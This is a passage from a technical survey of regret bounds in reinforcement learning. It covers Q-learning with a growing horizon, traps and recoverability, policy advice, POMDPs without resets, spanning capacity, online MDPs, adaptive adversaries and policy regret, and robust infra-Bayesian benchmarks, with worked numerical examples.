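To prove it, let d_k be the expected reward at step k minus λ_π, and let D_k be the sum of these differences up to step k. By the definition of averaging time, every D_k lies between −τ_π and τ_π. The discounted sum of the d_k equals the sum of (1−γ)γ^k × D_k, because each d_k appears in D_k and all later sums, with a total weight of γ^k. The weights (1−γ)γ^k add to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of the D_k and also lies between −τ_π and τ_π.

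The planning horizon is L = 1/(1−γ), which is shorter than the effective horizon used in earlier sections. With γ = 0.99, L is 100, and the next 100 steps carry only 63% of the total discount weight. Dividing the lemma's bound by L shows that the error from judging a policy's average reward by its discounted value is at most τ_π/L per step. In the example, this bound is 10/100 = 0.1. A longer planning horizon reduces this error but requires more data.

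### Q-learning with a growing horizon

The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly without building a model of the environment. For each agent state s and action a, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) and a count N of how often it has tried the action there. With a fixed planning horizon, each step works as follows:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate in its current agent state.
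2. It receives a reward r and computes the next agent state s′.
3. It updates Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) + β/√N], capped at L.

All estimates start at L, the highest possible discounted reward, so an untried action looks as good as possible. The bonus β/√N, where β = 4 × L^(3/2) × √ln(2T²), keeps rarely tried actions attractive. The step size α is (1+2L)/(N+2L). With L = 10, it is 1 on the first try and 0.175 on the hundredth, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary average. These step sizes prevent estimation errors from growing exponentially as the agent builds estimates on other estimates.

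For a fixed L and a run of T steps, the regret against a policy π is at most of order

L^(3/2) × √(SAT) + (Δ + τ_π/L) × T,

apart from logarithms and smaller terms, where A is the number of actions. The first term is the loss from learning, which grows with the planning horizon. The part τ_π/L comes from the lemma and shrinks with it. If L is T^(1/5), both grow as T^(4/5).

Since the agent doesn't know T in advance, it resets L to the fifth root of the step number at steps 20, 40, 80 and so on. It also raises all its estimates by the increase in L, to keep them optimistic, and resets its counts to zero. The next visit to each pair of agent state and action then overwrites the old estimate. This wastes experience, and Dong and colleagues do it only to simplify the proof.

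Their main theorem holds for every policy π and every T:

regret against π ≤ (120√(SA ln(2T²)) + 5τ_π) × T^(4/5) + 3ΔT + (54SA + 18 ln T) × T^(1/5) + 2τ_π⁵.

The number of environment states doesn't appear in the bound. The last term covers the first τ_π⁵ steps, before the planning horizon reaches τ_π. The proof treats all reward in those steps as lost. Since the algorithm doesn't depend on π, the theorem also bounds regret against the class of all policies with averaging times up to τ, for any τ.

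Suppose SA = 100, τ = 10 and the distortion is zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per step is about (√100 + 10)/T^(1/5), so reducing it to 0.1 takes T = 200⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹¹ steps. The smaller terms add only about 120,000 units of regret over the whole run. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included, reaching 0.1 takes about 4 × 10²⁵ steps.

If the averaging time τ is ten times as long, the agent needs 100,000 times as many steps to reach the same value of τ/T^(1/5). Dong and colleagues suspect that a better agent could improve on the T^(4/5) rate, and they conjecture that no agent can do better than T^(2/3). With the same coefficients, a T^(2/3) rate would reduce the number of steps needed from 3.2 × 10¹¹ to 8 million. Their own method can reach that rate if it is given T in advance.

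### How much distortion is tolerable

If the best policy based on agent states has a finite averaging time, the agent's long-run average reward is at most 4Δ below the best possible in the environment. The theorem, with that policy as the comparator, shows that the agent falls short of it by at most 3Δ in the long run. That policy in turn falls short of the best policy overall by at most Δ.

Some older planning methods that group states do worse, even when given a correct model of the environment. Their loss per step can be nearly the distortion multiplied by an averaging time. With a distortion of 0.01 and an averaging time of 50, they can lose about 0.5 per step, while this agent loses at most 0.04.

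But distortion is a difference in total reward, and the guarantee uses it to bound the loss per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a distortion of 0.25 is enough to make the guarantee vacuous. If an agent can't tell room A from room B in the example above, its distortion is about 1,000.

A simulation by Dong and colleagues shows that an agent can do well without meeting this requirement. Their agent runs a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 at each step, while fast service always finishes in one step but costs $0.50. Arrivals depend on the station's reputation. If each of the last 12 customers needed only one step, a new customer arrives at every opportunity. Otherwise, the probability drops to about 0.1.

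The agent state records only whether a customer is present. The following profits come from the formula that Dong and colleagues give for a policy that uses fast service at random:

| Probability of fast service | Chance that the last 12 customers all took one step | Average profit per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | $0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | $0.085 |
| 0.5 | 3% | $0.082 |
| 0.9 | 54% | $0.30 |
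| 1 | 100% | $0.50 |

A little fast service adds cost without restoring the station's reputation, so an agent that makes small changes and keeps those that help will stay with slow service. Dong and colleagues prove this for an agent that estimates the slope of the profit curve and for one that also estimates its curvature. In 200 simulated runs, their Q-learning agent eventually improved on slow service because it learned that its choices affect later arrivals.

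The theorem doesn't explain this success. After one slow service, about 120 steps pass before 12 more customers have come and gone. Over those steps, fast service earns about $0.05 per step instead of $0.50, losing about $54 in total. The agent can't distinguish a history with a recent slow service from one without, so the agent's distortion is roughly 50, and a limit of 4 × 50 on the loss per step is meaningless. The successful agent also used a bonus about a ninth as large as the theorem's and never reset its counts. With the theorem's settings, the agent took a very long time to improve.

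### The condition hidden in the comparator class

Dong and colleagues state that their agent can operate "with some level of competence in any environment". The theorem holds in every environment, but a policy's averaging time is defined over all histories, including those in which something irreversible has already happened.

In the two-environment example, every policy averages 1 from a history in heaven and 0 from a history in hell, so no single λ_π is close to both. The averaging time would have to be at least 500 over 1,000 steps and at least 500,000 over a million steps, so it is infinite for every policy. The class of policies with averaging times up to τ is therefore empty for every τ, which makes a regret bound against it vacuous.

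One avoidable trap is enough to cause this problem. Suppose a policy can earn 0.8 per step forever in a building, but a single lever permanently locks the agent in a room without reward. A policy that never pulls the lever still has an infinite averaging time, because the definition also covers starting from histories in which the lever has already been pulled. Every policy earns 0 in the locked room, so only policies with a long-run average of 0 can have a finite averaging time and remain as comparators.

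The proof shows why the definition has to include such histories. It starts with discounted regret, which compares the learner with the comparator from the learner's state. It then uses the lemma to replace the comparator's value after each of the learner's histories with λ_π/(1−γ). This replacement works only if the comparator would do about as well from the learner's history as from its own, which is false once the learner is in hell.

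The theorem therefore assumes a kind of recoverability of the comparator instead of the environment. Some policy must be able to take over after anything the learner does and soon earn its usual average reward. This is weaker than requiring the same of the optimal policy, which may take far longer to reach its average. The agent is still as optimistic as UCRL2, so it has no way of avoiding traps.

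### Choosing from a list of policies

A learner may already have a few candidate policies. For example, a robot may have one walking policy for each type of terrain but no sensor that identifies the terrain. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013) study a learner that receives a list of m policies, and they measure its regret against the long-run average reward of the best policy on the list.

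They assume that the best policy on the list has a finite span H and a single recurrent class, so it reaches the same average reward from every state. As before, this rules out traps, because the best policy must be able to recover from any state that another policy on the list leads the learner into. The other policies may have several recurrent classes, and the best policy on the list need not be optimal for the MDP.

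The algorithm, RLPA, treats each policy somewhat like a bandit arm, except that one pull isn't informative. Each time the learner switches policies, the new one may start in a bad state and lose up to about H units of reward before it settles. After K separate runs with n steps in total, a policy's observed average reward can therefore differ from its true average by an amount of order H/√n + HK/n. To keep K small, the algorithm may run a policy until its total number of steps has doubled.

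RLPA always selects the policy with the highest plausible average reward. It does not take H as an input, so it uses a guess that grows over time. If a policy's observed rewards are lower than the guess allows, RLPA drops that policy until the next trial, which starts again with the full list and a larger guess. As a result, the spans of the other policies don't affect the main bound.

If f(T) is the guess after T steps, the regret is of order f(T) × √(mT) and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Azar and colleagues recommend f(T) = ln T, which makes the rate √(mT) apart from logarithms. With ten policies and a million steps, √(mT) is about 3,200. But the theorem's constants are so large that, with a failure probability of 0.01, the full bound exceeds T until about 160 million steps.

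The bound also applies only once the guess f(T) reaches the true span H. With f(T) = ln T, that takes e^H steps, which is about 22,000 for a span of 10 but 5 × 10²¹ for a span of 50. With f(T) = T^(1/4), the bound would apply to a span of 50 after 50⁴, or about 6 million, steps, but regret would then grow as T^(3/4). A designer who knows nothing about the span therefore has to choose between regret that grows faster and a bound that may take extremely long to apply.

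If every policy on the list has a single recurrent class and the best one outperforms the others by a clear margin, Azar and colleagues also obtain a regret bound that grows only with powers of ln T. This bound is inversely proportional to the margin, so the √T bound is better when the margin is small.

The experiments used square grids with four possible sets of movement rules, and RLPA was given the best policy for each set. Over 100,000 steps, RLPA's regret per step hardly changed as the grid grew, while UCRL2's rose until it was close to the maximum. RLPA also beat a version of UCRL2 that was given the four possible sets of rules, except on small grids. Because RLPA's policies included the optimal one for the true rules, these tests don't show how it performs when all the policies it is given are poor.

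### Homing without a reset

Listing every policy with a short memory is impractical. If an agent has two actions and two possible observations, there are 1,024 sequences of ten observations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) deterministic policies that choose an action based on the last ten. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, compete with the best policy of any kind in an environment whose state the agent can't see.

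A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state, but doesn't see the state itself. The agent can at best maintain a belief, a probability for each state. It can't easily test two policies from the same starting point, because it doesn't know which state it is in and nothing resets the environment.

Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the POMDP is connected, meaning that from every state, some policy reaches every other state with positive probability. They use this to build an approximate reset, called a homing strategy, which makes the agent's starting point matter less. After K homing actions, the probabilities of being in each state differ by a total of at most 1/2 between any two starting beliefs. Each repetition halves this bound, so after ten repetitions the difference is less than 0.001.

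With one adjustment, acting at random is a homing strategy in every connected POMDP. Suppose an agent must switch between two rooms at every step. After 100 steps it is back where it started, so random actions never erase the difference between the two starting points. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore add an imaginary action "stay", for which the agent takes no real step. If the agent chooses "stay" or "move" with equal probability, one homing action puts it in each room with probability 1/2, wherever it began.

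Their simpler algorithm proceeds in phases, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. The agent runs each policy with a memory of t steps many times, for t steps each, and homes after each run.
2. It then alternates between t steps of the policy with the best average and another round of homing.
3. It continues step 2 long enough that all the time spent on testing becomes a negligible share of the run.

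The agent never stops homing, and it earns no useful reward while it does so. But each round of homing takes only about K × log₂ t steps, while the policy runs for t steps. With K = 100, homing takes half the time in step 2 at t = 1,000, 12% at t = 10,000 and under 2% at t = 100,000. The average reward therefore converges to the best possible with probability 1.

There are so many policies that no agent could wait for t to reach 1,000. A second algorithm acts at random between rounds of homing, estimates the probability of each observation after each short history, and calculates a good policy from these estimates. Let τ be the time an optimal policy needs before its average reward is within ε of its long-run value from every starting belief. The algorithm gets within 2ε of the best average reward in a number of steps that is exponential in τ and polynomial in K and in the numbers of actions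 and observations. For two actions, two observations and τ = 10, the number of random trials is of order 4⁴⁰/ε², or about 10²⁴/ε².

The number of hidden states doesn't appear in this bound, but K can depend on it. In a corridor of N rooms, an agent that walks at random needs on the order of N² steps before its position is nearly independent of where it started, or about a million steps for 1,000 rooms. The homing strategy would also be a poor choice near anything dangerous, because random actions can lead to the quasi-traps that Kosoy describes, even though connectivity excludes permanent harm.

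Even-Dar and colleagues thought an exponential dependence on τ was the best possible in general, given how hard planning in POMDPs is. Later researchers made progress by adding assumptions. One is observability, which means that two clearly different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different probabilities for the next observation, so the agent can't stay confused about the state for long. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a learning algorithm for such problems that runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Earlier algorithms required strong assumptions, such as deterministic transitions, or relied on a subroutine for a planning or estimation problem with no known efficient solution.

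### When the class itself decides

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study how many samples a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best in an arbitrary class of deterministic policies. They do not assume that the class contains an optimal policy or that the learner can model the environment. Each episode has H steps and a total reward of at most 1.

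The learner has three obvious methods: test every policy separately, learn about every action in every state, or act at random and reuse each episode to evaluate all the policies that would have acted the same way. With S states and A actions, the best of these needs min(number of policies, SA, A^H)/ε² episodes, ignoring factors of H and logarithms, and for some policy classes no method does much better.

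For others, this figure is far too high. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each policy takes action 1 in one state and action 0 everywhere else. With 20 steps per episode and a very large number of states, the three methods need about 10⁶/ε² episodes. But each policy takes action 1 at most once in an episode, so a learner can collect data on the whole class at once by taking action 1 at one randomly chosen step and action 0 at all others.

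Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity C of a class to measure this kind of simplicity:

C is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at any single step h of any deterministic MDP.

In the example, a policy can leave the path of "always 0" at any of the first h steps or not at all, so the class can reach at most h + 1 pairs at step h. With 20 steps, C is 21. If policies may take action 1 in up to ℓ states, C is of order H^ℓ. In learning from logged data, spanning capacity also equals the coverage coefficient of the best possible log for the whole class, in the MDP where that coefficient is largest.

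A large C makes learning slow because a reward may be hidden behind any one of the C reachable pairs. Each episode tests a single pair, so a learner needs about C episodes to find the reward. With a simulator that can start in any state, a learner needs at most about H × C × ln(number of policies)/ε² samples. It draws one random outcome for each state and action that the class can reach, which produces a deterministic tree with at most H × C entries. It then runs every policy on that tree and averages the results over many such trees. Together, the two arguments determine the number of samples up to a factor of H and a logarithm.

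If each action has a fixed next state, the upper bound also holds for a learner without a simulator and leads to a regret bound. The learner searches for HC/ε² episodes and uses the policy it finds for the rest. Over N episodes, the total loss is about HC/ε² + εN, which is smallest when ε is near (HC/N)^(1/3). In the example, with a million episodes and ignoring logarithmic factors, the total loss is then about 150,000, or 15% of the maximum.

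With random transitions and no simulator, a small spanning capacity isn't enough for efficient learning. Jia and colleagues construct a policy class for which the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial in C, H and 1/ε. Each episode takes place in one of 2^(2H) combination locks, chosen at random. In some of the locks, the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward from 1/2 to 3/4. A learner with a simulator can try the same lock repeatedly, but one without will almost never see a lock twice. Ignoring constants, the lower bound on episodes exceeds their upper bound on the class's spanning capacity only when episodes are very long, with H in the tens of thousands.

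Jia and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, POPLER, for classes that have both a small C and a "sunflower" structure. In a class with this structure, a small core of k policies can produce every sequence of states and actions that any policy in the class can, except for sequences that pass through a few special states, at most D for each policy. POPLER runs randomly chosen core policies to evaluate the rest, and separately estimates what happens at special states that it reaches often enough to matter. It needs on the order of (1/ε² + H × D⁶ × C/ε⁴) × k² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither a small C nor a sunflower structure is sufficient alone, and the paper leaves open whether a single condition is both necessary and sufficient.

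All these counts assume that the environment resets after every episode. The class containing "always a" and "always b" has a spanning capacity C of only 2, so a small C doesn't help with the two-environment problem in a single run without resets.

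## Environments that change or react to the learner

An MDP has fixed rules, even if the learner has to discover them, but prices, demand and other people's behaviour don't, and they may change in response to the learner. Researchers handle such cases by letting an opponent choose part of the environment, and they prove bounds that hold whatever the opponent does. The opponent, which need not be hostile or even real, stands for everything that the learner's model can't predict.

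### The best fixed policy in hindsight

Suppose a bandit has two levers, and before each of T steps an opponent tosses a fair coin to decide which lever gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. A player who knew every toss in advance would collect T. Every learner collects T/2 on average, so its expected regret against the best sequence of actions is T/2, which is linear in T. The best single lever is a more reasonable comparator. Over a million steps, the lever that happens to do better yields about 500,400 on average, so a learner's expected regret against it is only about 400.

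In an MDP, the corresponding comparator is the best stationary policy. Regret again compares the learner with the comparator from the start, but the reward function r_t, which gives a reward for every state and action, may now change at every step. Both face the same sequence of reward functions. *Relax but stay in control* (2013) describes the comparator as the stationary policy one would pick if one knew the whole sequence.

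A fixed policy follows one rule throughout, but its actions can still vary with the state. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a store manager who knows how demand varies but not how prices and storage costs will change. A fixed policy might be to reorder whenever stock falls below 20 items. If prices double halfway through the run, perhaps no single threshold suits both halves, in which case low regret against the best threshold doesn't guarantee much profit.

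### One learning algorithm per state

Even-Dar and his co-authors assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. After each step, it also sees the whole reward function, including the rewards for states it didn't visit. One could treat every policy as a lever of a very large bandit, but with 100 states and four actions there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Their algorithm, MDP-E, instead runs a separate no-regret algorithm, such as Hedge, in every state. Each step works as follows:

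1. Every state's algorithm supplies a probability for each action. Together these make up the policy π_t, and the agent draws its action from the probabilities for its current state.
2. The agent sees r_t and computes Q_t(s, a) for every state and action. This is the total amount by which its rewards would exceed the long-run average of π_t if it took action a in state s, followed π_t afterwards, and r_t stayed in force forever.
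3. Every state's algorithm receives the Q-values for that state and updates its probabilities.

An action that gives no immediate reward but leads to a better state has a high Q-value, so the algorithm in the current state comes to choose it more often. Regret here is measured in long-run average reward. As in the episodic case, the performance difference lemma expresses it as a weighted average of the single-state algorithms' regrets, so the number of states doesn't appear in the expression.

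The mixing time τ here is a number such that, under every policy, each step multiplies the difference between any two probability distributions over states by at most e^(−1/τ). It limits how much difference a single action can make, because no Q-value exceeds 3τ. It also determines how far the agent's state distribution lags behind the long-run distribution of its current policy. The argument so far treats the agent as if it immediately earned the long-run average reward of π_t, but the agent keeps changing its policy, and its current state still depends on the earlier ones.

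To bound this lag, Even-Dar and his co-authors use the fact that each policy differs from the previous one by at most √(ln(A)/t), where A is the number of actions. The policy from k steps ago therefore differs from the current one by about k times as much, but its influence has faded by a factor of e^(−k/τ). The sum of k × e^(−k/τ) over all k is about τ², so the agent's distribution over states is within about 2τ²√(ln(A)/t) of the long-run distribution of π_t. Adding this up over the run gives the largest term of the bound:

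regret ≤ 4τ²√(T ln A) + smaller terms.

Suppose there are two rooms, and one action changes rooms with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. The mixing time τ is about 4.5, and the largest term in the regret bound is about 67,000 over a million steps, or 6.7% of the maximum reward. A mixing time ten times as long would make that term a hundred times larger. If the learner also has an action "stay", a policy that always chooses it never leaves the starting room, so τ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Requiring a finite mixing time for every policy is stronger than UCRL2's requirement that each state be reachable from every other under some policy.

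### Planning less often and seeing less

MDP-E recomputes all its Q-values at every step. The algorithm in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009) plans less often. It divides the run into phases that slowly grow longer, and at the start of each phase it computes the best policy for the average of all past reward functions. In a million steps, it does this about 39,000 times. Before each action, it adds small random numbers to the estimated values of the actions, which keeps the policy from changing abruptly between phases.

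The regret bound is weaker, of order T^(3/4) instead of √T, but the average regret goes to zero with probability 1 and not just in expectation. A variant of the algorithm replaces exact planning with Q-learning and works without known transition probabilities.

In practice, an agent rarely sees the rewards for actions it didn't take. Yu and his co-authors show that average regret can still go to zero when the agent sees only the rewards it receives. For this setting, Neu and György prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3) × (ln T)^(1/3) in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, assuming that the transitions are known and every policy mixes quickly. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 24,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a √T bound.

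Yu and his co-authors also strengthen the comparator by letting it change its policy up to K times. The average regret still goes to zero for any fixed K. In the store example, a comparator with K = 1 could use one threshold before prices double and another afterwards.

### Opponents who watch, and opponents who change the transitions

All of these results require an oblivious opponent, one who fixes the reward functions in advance. Yu and his co-authors show why with an example in which an agent repeatedly leaves a lobby for a left or right room and then returns. After the agent chooses a room, the opponent puts a reward of 1 in the other one, so the agent always earns 0. With the same rewards, at least one of the policies "always left" and "always right" would have earned 1 on a fixed share of the steps, so regret grows linearly with the number of steps.

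In an ordinary bandit, an agent can defend itself by choosing at random after the opponent has set the rewards. Here the agent chooses a room one step before the reward arrives, so the opponent has time to react.

In *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Shimkin (2003) studied opponents who can influence the transitions as well as the rewards. They found that no learner can guarantee vanishing regret against the best stationary policy in general. Their counterexample relied on the agent not seeing some of the rewards, whereas the example with two rooms works even if the agent sees everything. The agent can guarantee vanishing regret when the opponent alone controls the transitions, because the agent's action then affects only its immediate reward. Each state is then a separate problem, and the agent can run a no-regret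 algorithm in each.

The original benchmark is what the agent could earn by responding optimally to an opponent who acted with the observed frequencies. For the general case, Mannor and Shimkin replace it with a lower, convex function of those frequencies. An agent can always attain this new benchmark in the long run if it can keep returning to some fixed state. The new benchmark is never below the value of the game, which is the average reward the agent can secure against the worst possible opponent. In irreducible games, it is strictly above that value whenever the opponent's frequencies depart from a worst-case strategy. Wei, Hong and Lu, in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, compare their learner with the value of the game and prove sublinear regret against an arbitrary opponent.

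Small changes in the transitions add a limited amount of regret per step if they don't depend on the agent. Suppose MDP-E plans with a model whose transition probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most δ, for every state and action at every step. Each step adds error, but earlier errors fade, so the agent's distribution over states is off by at most about δτ, and its expected reward by at most half that. The same is true of the comparator, so regret grows by up to about δτ per step. This extra regret is linear in T, however small δ is. With δ = 0.001 and τ = 10, it is up to about 10,000 over a million steps.

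Published bounds degrade in similar ways. The guarantees in *Online learning in Markov decision processes with arbitrarily changing rewards and transitions* (Yu and Mannor, 2009) depend on how widely the transition probabilities may vary. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret grows linearly with the number of distinct graphs, which show where each move leads. If the graph is new every time, this bound is no better than the trivial one.

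### What would the opponent have done?

In the lobby example, "always left" looks good only because the comparison leaves the opponent's choices unchanged. If the agent had gone left every time, the opponent would have put every reward on the right, and the agent would still have earned 0. So the regret is linear even though no policy does better.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish two kinds of regret for this reason. Let r_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the reward at step t after the actions x_1 to x_t. In terms of rewards instead of losses, their definitions are

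External regret = max over actions y of E[Σ (r_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y) − r_t(x_1, …, x_t))],

Policy regret = max over actions y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) − E[Σ r_t(x_1, …, x_t)].

External regret compares the learner's total reward with what a fixed action y would have earned in each round if the learner's earlier actions had stayed the same. Policy regret compares it with what the learner would have earned by playing y from the start, including the opponent's reactions to y. The two are equal if the opponent is oblivious, meaning that its choices don't depend on the learner's actions.

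Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that knows the learner's algorithm but not its random choices. Every action gives a reward of 1 at step 1. From step 2 on, every action gives a reward of 0 if the learner began with its most likely first action, and 1 otherwise.

The learner's expected total reward is 1 + (1−p)(T−1), while a comparator that always takes some other action receives T, so policy regret is p(T−1). With two actions, p is at least 1/2, so policy regret is at least 499.5 over 1,000 steps. External regret is zero because, after any history, all actions give the same reward. This is the two-environment problem, except that an opponent chooses the environment after reading the learner's algorithm.

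Low external regret can even be a sign of bad behaviour. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve it by repeating an action to which the opponent always responds by making every action equally bad. The comparators then do as badly as the learner. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how serious this can be. Suppose the learner receives these rewards:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
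|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The opponent plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 steps:

| Learner | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |
| Always cooperates | 600 | 400 | 0 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. It does not in this game, where no learner can have both. Defecting gives at least 0.2 more reward than cooperating against any given move, so each time the learner cooperates, its external regret against "always defect" rises by at least 0.2. A learner with sublinear external regret must therefore defect at almost every step, and its average reward falls to about 0.2. If the goal is high reward, external regret is the wrong quantity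 to minimize against such an opponent.

### Opponents with a limited memory

An opponent has memory m if the reward depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Tit for tat has a memory of 1, while the opponent who punishes a first move forever needs unlimited memory. When the opponent's memory is bounded, Arora and colleagues show how to turn any bandit algorithm with sublinear external regret into one with sublinear policy regret. The new algorithm groups the steps into batches of B, repeats one action throughout each batch, and then gives the original algorithm the batch's average reward.

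In the game above, with B = 100, the average reward is at least 0.594 in a batch of cooperation and at most 0.208 in a batch of defection, whatever happened before. The original algorithm therefore learns that cooperating is better. In general, the opponent may still react to older actions during the first m steps of a batch. After that, the rewards are the same as if the learner had always taken the current action.

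If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, then for B > m

policy regret ≤ B × R(T/B) + mT/B + B.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/B rounds, each worth up to B. The second allows for losing the first m steps of every batch. If R(J) is of order √J, longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. The best batch size is then of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). For example, the bandit algorithm EXP3 has a bound of √(7Jk ln k) for k levers. With two levers, a memory of 1 and a million steps, batches of 47 steps give a bound of about 43,000, or 4.3% of the maximum reward. The algorithm doesn't need m as an input, but a memory of 10 would raise the bound to about 235,000.

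Bounded memory is a form of recoverability, since repeating any action for m steps removes the influence of earlier actions. Arora and colleagues compare it to the rapid recovery that Ryabko and Hutter require, but obtain a calculable rate. One could instead model such an opponent with a state that records the last m actions, but two levers and m = 20 would require about a million states.

A penalty for switching levers also gives the environment a memory of 1, because the reward depends on the previous action. A rough calculation shows why a bandit learner then can't avoid the T^(2/3) rate. Suppose each switch carries a penalty of 1 and the rewards of both levers drift up and down together, so the learner can compare them only by playing one soon after the other. If one lever is better by ε, finding out which takes about 1/ε² comparisons, and the penalties add up to about 1/ε². A learner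 that doesn't compare them loses about εT. The worst case is the ε that makes these two losses equal, which is T^(−1/3), and each loss is then T^(2/3). Over a million steps, this worst-case gap is 0.01 and the loss is about 10,000.

Without a penalty for changing levers, each comparison would lose only about ε, for a total of 1/ε. The losses would then be equal at ε = 1/√T, which gives the usual rate of √T. A learner that sees the rewards of both levers can compare them without changing levers.

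In 2006, de Farias and Megiddo proposed methods for choosing among experts in reactive environments. Each expert recommends actions, and the learner can judge an expert only by following it for a while. According to Arora and colleagues, the 2006 analysis doesn't use regret, and it assumes that the learner can find the true value of any constant action, at any point in the run, by repeating it for long enough. This assumption holds against tit for tat but fails against an opponent who never forgives a first move. Even-Dar and his co-authors note that their own problem is easier because the agent can evaluate policies it isn't following. They add that de Farias and Megiddo's method would need exponential time and memory on that problem.

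### Policy regret in Markov games

A Markov game is an MDP in which an opponent also acts. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers repeated episodes in which the opponent's policy may depend on the learner's earlier policies. The state resets after each episode, but this doesn't prevent traps unless the opponent's memory is also reset, and here it isn't. The paper shows that an opponent can respond to the learner's first policy as Arora's opponent responds to the first action. If the learner begins with its most likely policy, the opponent plays a policy that keeps the learner's reward low in every later episode. External regret is again zero, while policy regret is linear in the number of episodes.

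Bounded memory helps less here than in a bandit, because the learner has so many policies. Suppose the opponent remembers only the last episode and gives high rewards only if the learner used one particular policy in it. With two actions, ten states and episodes of five steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies, and the learner may have to try most of them. The batching method still applies if each policy is treated as a lever, but EXP3's bound contains the square root of the number of levers. A useful guarantee needs a further assumption, for example that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies.

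### The reward that a set of environments guarantees

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) changes the benchmark instead of restricting the opponent's memory. The paper is part of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of learning in environments too complex for the learner to model exactly. One of its examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also react to its earlier actions. The robot can still model limits on what people might do.

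Such a model M assigns to each action a a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on the whole history. An environment that always stays within these sets is consistent with M. Let f_M(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a over the distributions in M(a). The regret against M is

REG(M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of [T × max_a f_M(a) − E(Σ r_t)].

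The benchmark is the reward per round that the best action guarantees under M. An action can be a policy for a whole episode, so episodic reinforcement learning is a special case.

Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark partly because the best policy in hindsight is too strong a comparator here. They cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against that policy must grow exponentially with episode length.

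Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how nature behaves. In each round it chooses its action probabilities so that, for every model M in its class,

(reward guaranteed by M) − (reward the estimate predicts for the learner) ≤ d + γ × (distance from the estimate to M),

with d as small as possible. The constant γ says how much reward the learner will give up for information. The distance is zero if the estimate's predictions lie inside the sets of M, so a vague model counts as correct as long as nothing contradicts it.

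Suppose M is true, the distances to it add up to at most β over T rounds, and the predicted rewards exceed the real expected rewards by at most α in total. Summing the inequality over all rounds then gives a regret of at most dT + γβ + α. Appel and Kosoy build an estimator with small α and β by imitating a prediction market.

For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, their regret is of order

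H × √(S³AT),

apart from logarithms. The previous bound for this problem was of order H² × (SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T but more slowly with S. With H = 10 and A = 5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower after about 50 episodes if there are ten states, but only after about 500 million if there are 100. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a √T rate here.

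### When the environment is kinder than the worst case

A guaranteed reward can be far below what the learner could earn. In the tit for tat example, if the actions are single moves and the model allows the opponent to do anything, cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 0.2, so the benchmark is 0.2. A learner that always defects meets this benchmark, although it could have earned 0.6.

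A better model would raise the benchmark. If each round is a block of 100 moves and the model includes the opponent's habit of copying the learner's previous move, cooperating throughout guarantees a reward of 0.594 per move. A better model can't raise the benchmark against an opponent who punishes a first move forever. Every action may give a reward of 0 from step 2 on, so a model that describes a single step has a benchmark of 0, which every learner meets.

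Several models in the class may be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that low regret against all of them means nearly matching the highest of their guarantees. Suppose lever A actually pays 0.9 and lever B pays 0.5. In one model, A pays between 0.4 and 1 and B pays exactly 0.5, so the model guarantees 0.5. If the class also contains a model in which A pays between 0.8 and 1, the learner must average about 0.8. Without that model, the learner can stay with lever B and lose 0.4 per step compared with A. Adding precise models to the class reduces this loss but gives the learner more to learn.

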